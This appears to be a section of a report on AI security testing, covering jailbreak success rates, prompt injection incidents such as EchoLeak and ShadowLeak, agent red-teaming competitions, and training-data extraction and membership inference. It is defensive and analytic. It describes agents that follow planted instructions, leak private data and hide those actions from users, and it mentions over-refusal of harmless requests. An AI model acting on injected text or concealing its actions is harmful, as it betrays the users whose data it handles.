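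The user also can't prepare every question in advance, because someone whose experiment fails will want to ask about that particular failure. A technique that works across the whole domain will probably work for that question too.

A universal jailbreak doesn't have to work every time. If a technique works on 90% of requests and its failures are independent, it has only about a 12% chance of working on all 20 questions at the first attempt. But the user can rephrase the few that fail or look for those answers elsewhere.

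*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak in similarly practical terms, as a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information over many interactions. Accuracy matters because a jailbreak could get past the safeguards and still produce poor answers. AISI, where Davies works on jailbreaks, found that the universal jailbreaks it discovered gave answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

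In its "Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5" (2026), Anthropic said that it tries to make any jailbreak either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to detect successful attacks quickly through monitoring. Keeping jailbreaks narrow can also help with detection, because a user who has to find a separate jailbreak for every step will probably make more failed attempts, giving the company more chances to notice.

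Narrow jailbreaks can still be serious when one answer is enough to cause harm. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that reveals an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, which might be all an attacker needs from the model.

### Cisco's test of 15 closed models

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared single-message attacks with attacks that continue over several messages, known as multi-turn attacks. They work for Cisco, and in May 2026 they published results for 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could respond to the model's answers. The success rates below are shares of prompts and of multi-turn attacks:

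| Model | Single message | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

The differences are much too large to be chance. GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate was 22 percentage points higher than its single-message rate, and the margin of error for the multi-turn rate would be about four points either way if the 466 attacks were independent. A buyer who saw only the single-message results would have thought GPT-5.4 almost as resistant as Claude Opus 4.5.

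Multi-turn attackers can learn from a refusal, split a request into parts or build up to it gradually. They may also simply get more chances. According to *MT-JailBench* (2026), extra chances can make one multi-turn method look better than another.

Multi-turn attacks succeeded less often than single-turn attacks against Amazon's three Nova models. If both tests had used the same requests, a multi-turn attacker could have started with the single message that worked and done at least as well. The Nova results therefore suggest that differences between the two sets of attacks account for some of the gap between single-turn and multi-turn success rates. Cisco had also chosen some of its prompts because they were known to succeed often.

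The success of multi-turn attacks depended much more on the model than on the strategy. Average success rates ranged from 20% for one form of gradual escalation to 30% for role play, but within each strategy the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 89 percentage points apart. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks against it.

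Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need more protection. It concludes in its summary that none of the 15 models "can be characterized as safe under iterative attack". That is true if "safe" means that no attack ever works, but it groups a model that failed 8% of the time with one that failed 88% of the time. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Conley and Chang had found in November 2025 that open-weight models were two to ten times as vulnerable to multi-turn attacks as to single-message ones.

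The test can't show how easily someone could get help with severe misuse, such as building a biological weapon. Its single prompts covered a wide range of content, and those about hate speech, profanity and specialised advice succeeded most often. Most of the multi-turn categories had only about five attacks per model, too few to estimate any one danger reliably. The test also used existing labels of success without rechecking them, and those labels don't establish whether an answer would help someone cause serious harm.

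Cisco tested the models without the filters and other controls that a finished product might have. It also didn't measure how long an expert would need to find a universal jailbreak. GPT-5.4's 24.68% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often attempts to get help with a weapon would succeed. That rate could be far lower if the subject is heavily protected, or higher if the attacker has more skill and time than Cisco's test allowed.

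### Why resistance varies

AISI's work addresses severe misuse more directly, because its experts look for universal jailbreaks in areas such as biology. By December 2025 they had found one for every system they tested. The time this took varied greatly, even among models released at about the same time. AISI attributes the variation to the subject of the request, the developer and the kind of access.

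Davies reports that finding a universal jailbreak for one model took about five hours for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Companies have invested heavily in protecting against biological misuse, and a classifier built for that subject may do nothing about others. AISI adds that misuse is easier to prevent in a subject with few legitimate uses, because a developer can block more requests without turning away many ordinary users. Hacking is harder to prevent this way because much of the same work is useful for security.

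This also explains some seemingly contradictory reports about new models. A developer may report strong resistance to biological misuse on the same day that people share offensive answers from the model online. Both reports can be right because they concern different safeguards. Protection can even be uneven within one subject, and AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

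Developers also differ in how much they spend on safeguards and which products they apply them to. Davies reports that recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak. In 2026, Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Capability explains little of these differences. When AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. This fits the argument by Wei and colleagues in 2023 that scaling models up would not by itself remove the conflict between following instructions and refusing. They also argued that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Otherwise, in an example from AISI, an attacker could talk to a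 capable model in a language that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand.

AISI's times are only a rough guide, and Davies says the team is looking for better measures. A difference between ten minutes and five hours is still informative, but a difference between four hours and five might not be.

The third source of variation is how people get access to the model. When a company runs a closed model on its own servers, it can check every request with a classifier, suspend suspicious users and add protections after a finding. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off any separate classifier and cheaply retrain the model to stop refusing. The developer can't patch copies already downloaded. Letting customers retrain a closed model can create some of the same weaknesses, even if the parameters remain private.

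An open-weight model can do very well in a jailbreak test and still be easy to misuse. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, scored at least 99 on all three kinds of attack in *aiXamine*, slightly better than Claude 4.5 overall. But those attacks used prompts, and someone who has the model's parameters doesn't need a clever prompt to misuse it. Developers can make misuse harder by leaving some dangerous material out of the training data, so the model has less harmful knowledge for an attacker to unlock. AISI has seen early evidence that this can work without removing useful abilities, although it is unclear how precisely developers can separate those abilities from harmful knowledge.

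## Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. When a customer asks a garden shop's chatbot whether a hedge trimmer is any good, the shop's software combines the shop's instructions, the customer's question and the product reviews into one text for the model. If a review contains instructions addressed to the chatbot, the model may follow them, an attack known as prompt injection.

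Databases once had a similar problem, because attackers could type commands into boxes meant for names and addresses. Programmers learned to send commands and data separately, so that the database never treats a name as a command. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that checking the format of the input works less well for language models, because ordinary language has no fixed format. Developers can mark where a review begins and ends and tell the model to treat it only as information, but training can't guarantee that the model will always respect those marks.

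A model also cannot simply ignore every instruction it finds in a document. For example, a programmer may ask a coding agent to install a tool by following its manual, which a stranger wrote. The agent then has to work out which of the manual's instructions the programmer would want it to follow.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the system, like the tester who told the garden shop's chatbot a story about a lost handbook. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in a web page, email or file that the system will read while working for someone else. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* calls this "agent hijacking".

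Definitions of "prompt injection" vary. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) uses the term only for attacks by a third party, as distinct from jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. The distinction matters for defence because a model can often recognise a jailbreak by the harmful request, while an injected command may look ordinary. For example, a shop's owner might routinely ask a model to email last month's orders to an accountant, but an attacker could steal the orders by putting the same instruction in a product review. A model that refuses every harmful request might still send them, because the problem is who gave the instruction.

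Indirect attacks also seem harder to stop. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. In OpenAI's tests, indirect attacks on the same model succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. The tests may have differed in other ways, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

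### Why agents raise the stakes

A planted review might only make a simple chatbot praise a bad hedge trimmer, but it could do far more damage through an agent that can email customer records.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, says data theft by prompt injection requires three things: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Some other attacks don't require all three. If an agent reads strangers' emails and can delete files, an attacker could email it instructions to delete valuable files, even if the agent has no way to send data out.

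The user may not notice either kind of attack. Most people read an agent's final answer but not the long log of its actions, so an attacker can try to hide the theft by also instructing the agent to leave it out of the answer.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, had all three ingredients. It could read both an employee's internal files and emails from outside the company, and its answers could contain web addresses that the application contacted automatically.

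Aim Security, a start-up, spent about three months studying how Copilot worked. In January 2025 it found that an outsider could steal confidential information by sending an employee one email. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow instructions hidden in the email. Its answer could include a web address that carried confidential details out of the company.

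To prevent this, Microsoft had given Copilot a classifier to detect injected commands, a filter that removed outside links from answers and a rule restricting which sites the application could contact. Aim found a way past each one. The flaw, which Aim named EchoLeak, is recorded as CVE-2025-32711 in the public list of software vulnerabilities.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft tried to fix it in April but found more problems in May. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft deployed the full fix on its own servers later in the spring, so customers had nothing to install. Aim waited until 11 June to publish. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, said five months was very long for such a repair. He attributed the delay partly to the time Microsoft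 needed to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them.

Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. It rated the vulnerability's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Copilot had a similar flaw before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack that a researcher reported in February 2024, in which a malicious email made Copilot gather private data and put it in a link. The attack worked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, but six months later Aim found a version that needed no click, so the fix had evidently not removed the general weakness.

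In June 2025 researchers reported ShadowLeak, a prompt injection flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email could make the tool search the inbox and send what it found to an attacker. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might not have noticed. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August.

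### The 2025 agent competition

EchoLeak was one flaw in one product, but a public competition run by Gray Swan from 8 March to 6 April 2025 tested how widespread such weaknesses were. AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models, competing for a share of $171,800 in prizes.

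The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, rules for the agent and a violation for participants to cause. In one, the agent was a medical clerk that could look up patients' records, and an attack succeeded if the clerk disclosed another patient's information. In others, participants had to make the agent take a forbidden action, adopt a goal its rules prohibited or produce banned content. An AI judge gave a quick verdict, and AISI's experts could review appeals.

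More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about 3.4% of the total. Participants caused every type of violation on every model, but Gray Swan reports that success rates ranged from 1.47% to 6.49% depending on the model.

The paper reports an average success rate of 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones. These can't be simple shares of all 1.8 million attempts, since both are well above 3.4%, so they are more useful for comparing the two routes than for estimating risk. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8% for indirect attacks and 4.2% for direct ones. Some of the direct attacks were ones this report would call jailbreaks, such as a user asking for malicious code.

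The researchers then tried successful attacks on other models. Attacks that beat a robust model often worked on weaker models too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou says 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models.

The attacks also worked on models that had not taken part. The researchers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were new to the test. With one attack per type of violation, the researchers succeeded on 20% to 60% of the types, depending on the model. With ten per type, they succeeded on nearly all types for most models. The rates are high partly because every selected attack had already worked on at least one model. But real attackers can select attacks in the same way, and can practise on a model they control before attacking one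 whose owner might notice.

### Newer models and stronger attackers

Gray Swan has since run a recurring competition on indirect injection alone. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, followed by a public bounty for attacks on agents as companies actually deploy them.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the first round, which covered 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from the user in its final answer. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that real attackers usually lack. However, successes against each model kept accumulating at a roughly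 steady rate, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

Attacks again transferred better from strong models to weak ones than the other way around. Those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the tested attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones may therefore greatly overestimate its security. One template, with small changes of wording, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

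Newer models do better on this kind of test. On an indirect-injection benchmark that Schneier on Security discussed, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for its successor, Opus 5. For Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, the chance was 16.5%. In September 2026 Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of the same kind.

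But the choice of test can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.6 Luna did much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on the benchmark that Schneier discussed (43.9% against 20.0% within 15 attempts), but slightly better in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection (2.94% against 3.77%). Average results also vary widely. *INFUSE* (October 2026) found that an average of 19.6% of attack runs compromised the agent across the models it tested without added defences.

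Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, asked whether the good results would survive a better attacker. Recent Gemini models and some Claude models had fallen to fewer than 1% of the attacks saved from Gray Swan's competition. The researchers gave a team of AI agents up to 320 tries at each of 100 new scenarios and varied the model that the attacking agents ran on. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the target resisted every try:

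| Target model | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 tries | Stronger attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 tries | Stronger attacker, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

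Gemini 4 Argon looked invulnerable until the researchers changed the attacker. A robustness score therefore depends partly on the attacker, and it can become outdated when a more capable attacking model comes out, even if the target stays the same.

These figures probably overstate the danger to a finished product. The researchers switched off the defences that Google normally adds around its Gemini models. They also used harmless injected commands, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a task about booking a tutor, to test whether a model obeys the wrong person separately from whether it recognises a harmful act. A model that would log the blood pressure might still refuse to email a password.

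### Training the model to ignore injected commands

One defence is to train the model on examples in which the right response to an injected command is to carry on with the user's task. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, taught a model to rank instructions by source, with the developer's first, the user's next and text from tools or web pages last. The model became much more resistant to attacks, including some kinds it had not been trained on. It lost little general ability but refused more of the harmless requests written to resemble attacks.

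Training of this kind has probably contributed to the recent gains. Google's added defences were off in the Google DeepMind test, so the rise from 1% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 66% for Gemini 4 Argon came from the models themselves. But the models also differ in general capability, and the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from training against injection.

In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, Zorz (2026) reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may consist mostly of one attack repeated with small changes, which teaches the model little about other attacks. Red teams that are paid by the number of successes could easily produce such a collection.

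Even good training only makes a model less likely to obey an attacker. Defences tested only on fixed attacks have often failed against attackers who adapt to them. If the agent can still read private files and send email, one successful injection may be enough to leak those files.

### Limiting what an injected command can do

The other approach assumes that the model will sometimes obey an attacker and removes one of the ingredients that would make this harmful. For an assistant like Copilot, each choice has a different cost:

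| Ingredient | How a designer could remove it | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | Keep outside emails out of the assistant's answers | Summaries of messages from customers and suppliers |
| Private data | Block access to internal files while the assistant handles outside email | Answers that draw on both |
| A way out | Stop the application from loading outside links and images | Clickable sources and pictures in answers |

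Blocking the route by which data leaks looks like the easiest fix in this case. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon stopped its business assistant from displaying clickable links after a researcher found that it could leak data through them. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began stripping some links and images from incoming external content after EchoLeak. It also reportedly gave customers options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts, though using them makes Copilot less useful.

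Permissions can be partial. The garden shop could let its chatbot send order details only to the address on the customer's account, and enforce that rule with ordinary software. A planted review could still trigger an unwanted email, but the attacker wouldn't receive it. The shop could also require a person to approve every message, although someone who approves 200 a day will probably stop reading them carefully.

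Blocking actions one by one is difficult for an agent with dozens of tools, so some researchers have redesigned the agent. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues present their design, CaMeL, which uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan. The other reads the untrusted material and extracts what the plan needs, such as a date or an address, but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against the rules before taking it.

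Suppose a user asks an AI system to send a document to the address in yesterday's meeting notes. The notes can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads them. But an attacker who edited the notes could change the address, so the software needs a rule about who may receive the document.

On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That is a fairly small loss for a much firmer guarantee, but the guarantee depends on the quality of the rules, which someone has to write and maintain for each tool. It also doesn't cover attacks that change only what the user reads, such as a planted review that makes a summary misleading. And a plan written in advance suits some tasks poorly, because an agent fixing a program often can't know its next step until it has read an error message.

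### Whether developers expect a full solution

In December 2025, OpenAI said in a statement about its own AI browser that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams and social engineering on the web (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). According to VentureBeat, OpenAI also acknowledged that even sophisticated defences can't offer deterministic guarantees. Earlier in December, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that such attacks may never be fully mitigated, Tech Digest reports.

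Google DeepMind's researchers wrote in November 2026 that prompt injection was "quite far from solved". They recommend several layers of defence instead of model training alone. Gruss thinks a long-term fix is possible but would require fundamentally redesigning either the models or the applications around them to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

Schneier goes further than OpenAI and says prompt injection is impossible to prevent in the general case. A reader of his blog objected that the paper he cited is about jailbreaks, and that a model with a different architecture might not confuse trusted and untrusted text. The objection seems fair, because models that read everything as one stream may always be open to some injection, but that doesn't prove every possible design would be.

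## Membership inference and training-data extraction

Prompt injection can expose files that a model reads while it works, but a model can also leak its training data. Red teams test for this second kind of leak in two ways. In membership inference, they try to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. In training-data extraction, they try to get the model to output the data itself.

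Membership in the training data can be sensitive even if the attacker already has the record. If a clinic for a stigmatised illness trains a model on its patients' records, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns that the neighbour was a patient. Authors can also use membership inference to find out whether a company trained a model on their books, and researchers can use it to check whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions.

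### Comparing two explanations

Training lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its data. For a language model, the loss on a text is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. Text from the training data tends to have a lower loss than similar text the model wasn't trained on. The simplest membership test therefore labels every record with a loss below some threshold as a member of the training data.

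Some text, such as a consent form full of standard phrases, has a low loss in almost any good model, whether or not the model trained on it. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that this is why attackers also use a second model, called a reference model. If both models predict a text well, the text is probably just easy to predict, but if only the target model does, the target has more likely memorised it.

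Shokri and colleagues introduced membership inference against machine-learning models in 2017, according to the short history in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025). They trained imitations of the target model, some with a given record and some without it, and compared the outputs. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, turned this idea into a formal hypothesis test called the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA. If ℓ is the target model's loss on the record, the test calculates:

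Λ = p(ℓ | trained with the record) / p(ℓ | trained without the record)

To estimate the two likelihoods, the attacker trains many reference models, half with the record in their training data, and fits a bell curve to the results from each half. A large Λ suggests the record was in the target model's training data. If the attacker knew both distributions exactly, no other test based on the loss could find more members at the same false-alarm rate.

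Suppose reference models have an average loss of 2.0 on a patient's record if they trained on it and 2.6 if they didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.2 either way. If the target's loss is 2.0, Λ is about 90, which is strong evidence of membership. On the consent form, the reference models might have an average loss of 1.0 whether or not they trained on it. The target's loss would be lower than on the patient's record, but Λ would be close to 1, so the test would provide almost no evidence of membership either way.

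### Why average accuracy misleads

Like the judges that score attacks, a membership test has a true positive rate (here, the share of members it catches) and a false positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags). Suppose an attacker has records for 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the clinic's training data. A broad test and a cautious one might give these results:

| | Broad test | Cautious test |
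|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 60% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 0.1% |
| People correctly named as patients | 600 | 100 |
| People wrongly named as patients | 3,600 | 9 |
| Share of named people who were patients | 14% | 92% |
| Average accuracy | 60% | 55% |

Average accuracy here is the mean of the share of members and the share of non-members that the test labels correctly. The broad test scores better on this measure, although six out of seven people it names were never patients. The cautious test misses 900 patients, but it breaches the privacy of the 100 it finds, and an attacker could act on its results with some confidence.

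Carlini and colleagues found the same problem in published attacks. On a model that classifies small photographs, the simple loss threshold was about 60% accurate on average. Yet among the 1% of images it ranked most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. The researchers therefore recommended reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%.

At that rate, LiRA found 8.4% of members, while the researchers' version of the 2017 attack by Shokri and colleagues found 0.3%. Another older attack had a lower average accuracy than the 2017 one (53.5% against 59.6%) but found 2.2% of members. Choosing between those two attacks by average accuracy would have favored the one that was much worse at reliably identifying members.

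*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's success closely tracks the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on training data. Developers can measure this ratio without running an attack. In large language models the two losses are often nearly equal, which suggests that membership inference should be difficult.

### Results on language models

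Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five methods on open models with up to 12 billion parameters. They mainly reported the AUC, the chance that a method scores a random member higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. No method scored above 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code from GitHub.

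The researchers gave two main reasons. First, developers train language models on huge datasets, often for only about one pass, so a single document has little effect on the model. Second, non-members often share text with members. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training set also appeared in it.

Some earlier studies had reported much better results, but many had compared old documents from the training data with newer documents that the model could not have seen. A test can tell these apart by date and topic without detecting membership. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple classifiers that did not use the model at all outperformed the published attacks on several such datasets.

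The methods that Duan and colleagues tried used fairly little compute, so a stronger attack might have succeeded. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025) by training more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters each. The attack they used, LiRA, clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. Repeating the training data made the attack more effective. When the researchers trained a small model twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

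Banaei and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on OLMo 2 1B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the model's training data and the order in which the model processed it. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and chose one document from each pair at random. They then repeated the last major stage of the model's initial training with the chosen documents replacing some of the original text. The institute's original model served as the reference because its training in that stage was otherwise the same.

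For documents the model had seen once, the AUC was 0.767, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the main test found only 3.8% of members. If one document in 500 was a member, fewer than 1% of the documents the test flagged would be members. If half were members, the figure would be 79%. An adjusted version of the test found 8.8% of members, but it also used a reference model that no real attacker would have. A reference model trained on the same data in a different order worked almost as well, but an outsider would struggle to reproduce a company's secret training data.

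Documents that appeared more often in the training data were easier to identify. At the same false positive rate, the test found 6% of scientific papers with one copy in the data, 14% of those with two, 41% of those with four and 79% of those with eight. The higher figures are rough because each rests on only about 100 pairs. Short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange were also easier to identify than the papers. With a threshold set specifically for these posts, the test found 52% of those that appeared once.

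Testing a whole collection is much easier than testing one document. With 13 matched pairs, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A publisher might therefore be able to show that a company used its archive even if it can't prove that the company used any particular article. But the comparison documents have to be of the same kind as those in the collection. When the researchers compared 13 scientific papers that the model had never seen with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. The model had trained on other scientific papers, which made all such papers easier for it to predict.

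The trace also persisted through the training that turns a model into a chatbot, with 89% of the average effect remaining. A developer therefore can't rely on later safety training to hide which documents a model learned from. All these results come from fairly small models, so they don't show how exposed today's largest models are.

### What memorisation means

To infer membership, an attacker needs a candidate record, but extraction can reveal text the attacker has never seen. Suppose the garden shop trains its chatbot on old customer emails. A stranger who gets the chatbot to repeat an email containing a customer's home address has extracted training data. Extracting a long passage also shows that the passage was in the training data, because a model is extremely unlikely to produce it by chance.

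*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between two kinds of memorisation. A text is extractably memorised if an attacker without the training data can write a prompt that makes the model produce it word for word. It is discoverably memorised if the model produces it when given the words that came before it in the training data. Developers usually measure discoverable memorisation because they have the training data. Earlier studies had found that many language models discoverably memorise roughly 1% of their training data.

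Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily an attacker could extract a text and how easily LiRA could identify it as a member of the training set. A model that resists membership inference may therefore still reveal some of its training data, so a red team has to test for both membership inference and extraction.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues examined GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on public web pages. They used comparisons similar to membership tests to choose 1,800 passages of its output that looked memorised. With OpenAI's help, they confirmed that more than 600 were exact copies of training data. One contained a person's name, address, email, phone number and fax number. Some of the extracted text appeared in only one training document.

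That was a tiny fraction of GPT-2's training data, and the model was a research release with no safeguards against extraction. ChatGPT was a commercial product that OpenAI had trained to be a helpful assistant, and standard attacks recovered almost nothing from it. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found an unusual kind of prompt that made it stop responding like a chatbot and output training data about 150 times as often as usual. They recovered more than 10,000 training examples for about $200 in fees, and some of the examples included personal contact details.

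The researchers noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July and realised on 31 July that the output matched existing text. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, after a standard 90-day wait. According to 404 Media, the researchers said OpenAI had patched the flaw, and ChatGPT refused the request when the site's reporters tried it.

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers' account for general readers, points out that blocking this one kind of prompt was fairly easy but did not fix the general weakness, because the model had still memorised training data. The researchers recommended testing the underlying model as well as the finished product, because safety training had almost completely hidden the memorisation from the best tests available.

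In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported two new attacks that recovered thousands of memorised training examples from commercial models with safety training.

### Whole books from commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. These were their best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

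| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak needed | Cost of the main stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

The researchers counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly, so the matches are very unlikely to be coincidence. As a check, they tried the attack on a novel published after the models' training had ended, and it failed on all four models. Even the 4% from GPT-4.1 amounted to about 3,200 words.

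The table can't be used to rank the models by risk, because the researchers used different settings for each. They mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorised heavily, and most attempts recovered no more than 10% of a book. The results show that near-complete extraction was possible for a few books, but not that these models had memorised most of the books in their training data.

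The researchers told the four companies about the attack on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its app. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, the attack still worked on some of the systems.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) studied a different way to extract training data: fine-tuning, in which a customer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced about 7% of the test books on average, and never more than 26 words in a row. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on other books, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some of the test books. Fine-tuning on one novelist's work also made it possible to extract text from books by more than 30 other authors.

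These percentages cannot be compared directly with those of Ahmed and colleagues, because Liu and colleagues counted matches as short as five words and combined 100 answers to each prompt. When they fine-tuned models on one author's work and tested them on other authors' work, about three-quarters of the matched words were in runs of fewer than ten words. But GPT-4o reproduced 69% of the children's novel *Coraline* in passages of more than 50 words.

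The test books were not in the fine-tuning data, so the models must have learned them earlier. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as fine-tuning on modern fiction, while machine-written stories had little effect. The original version of Meta's Llama 3.1 readily reproduced books. The version trained to follow instructions barely did, but fine-tuning it brought back most of the memorised text. A company that tests only its standard chatbot could therefore miss a leak that appears when customers fine-tune the model.

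### Removing duplicates and filtering output

Repetition makes text easier to memorise, so developers often remove duplicate documents before training. Duan and colleagues found that membership inference worked less well on models trained without duplicates. But Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages from GPT-2 even though its developers had removed duplicate documents.

Nasr and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia, a family of open models, trained with and without duplicates in the data. Memorised text made up 0.55% of the larger original model's output and 0.60% of its deduplicated counterpart's. The smaller pair showed a similar pattern. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, 2024) found that combining several attacks could extract up to twice as much, and that removing duplicates didn't prevent this increase. Removing duplicate documents doesn't remove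 every repetition, because different documents can quote the same passage. A model can also memorise text it has seen in only one document.

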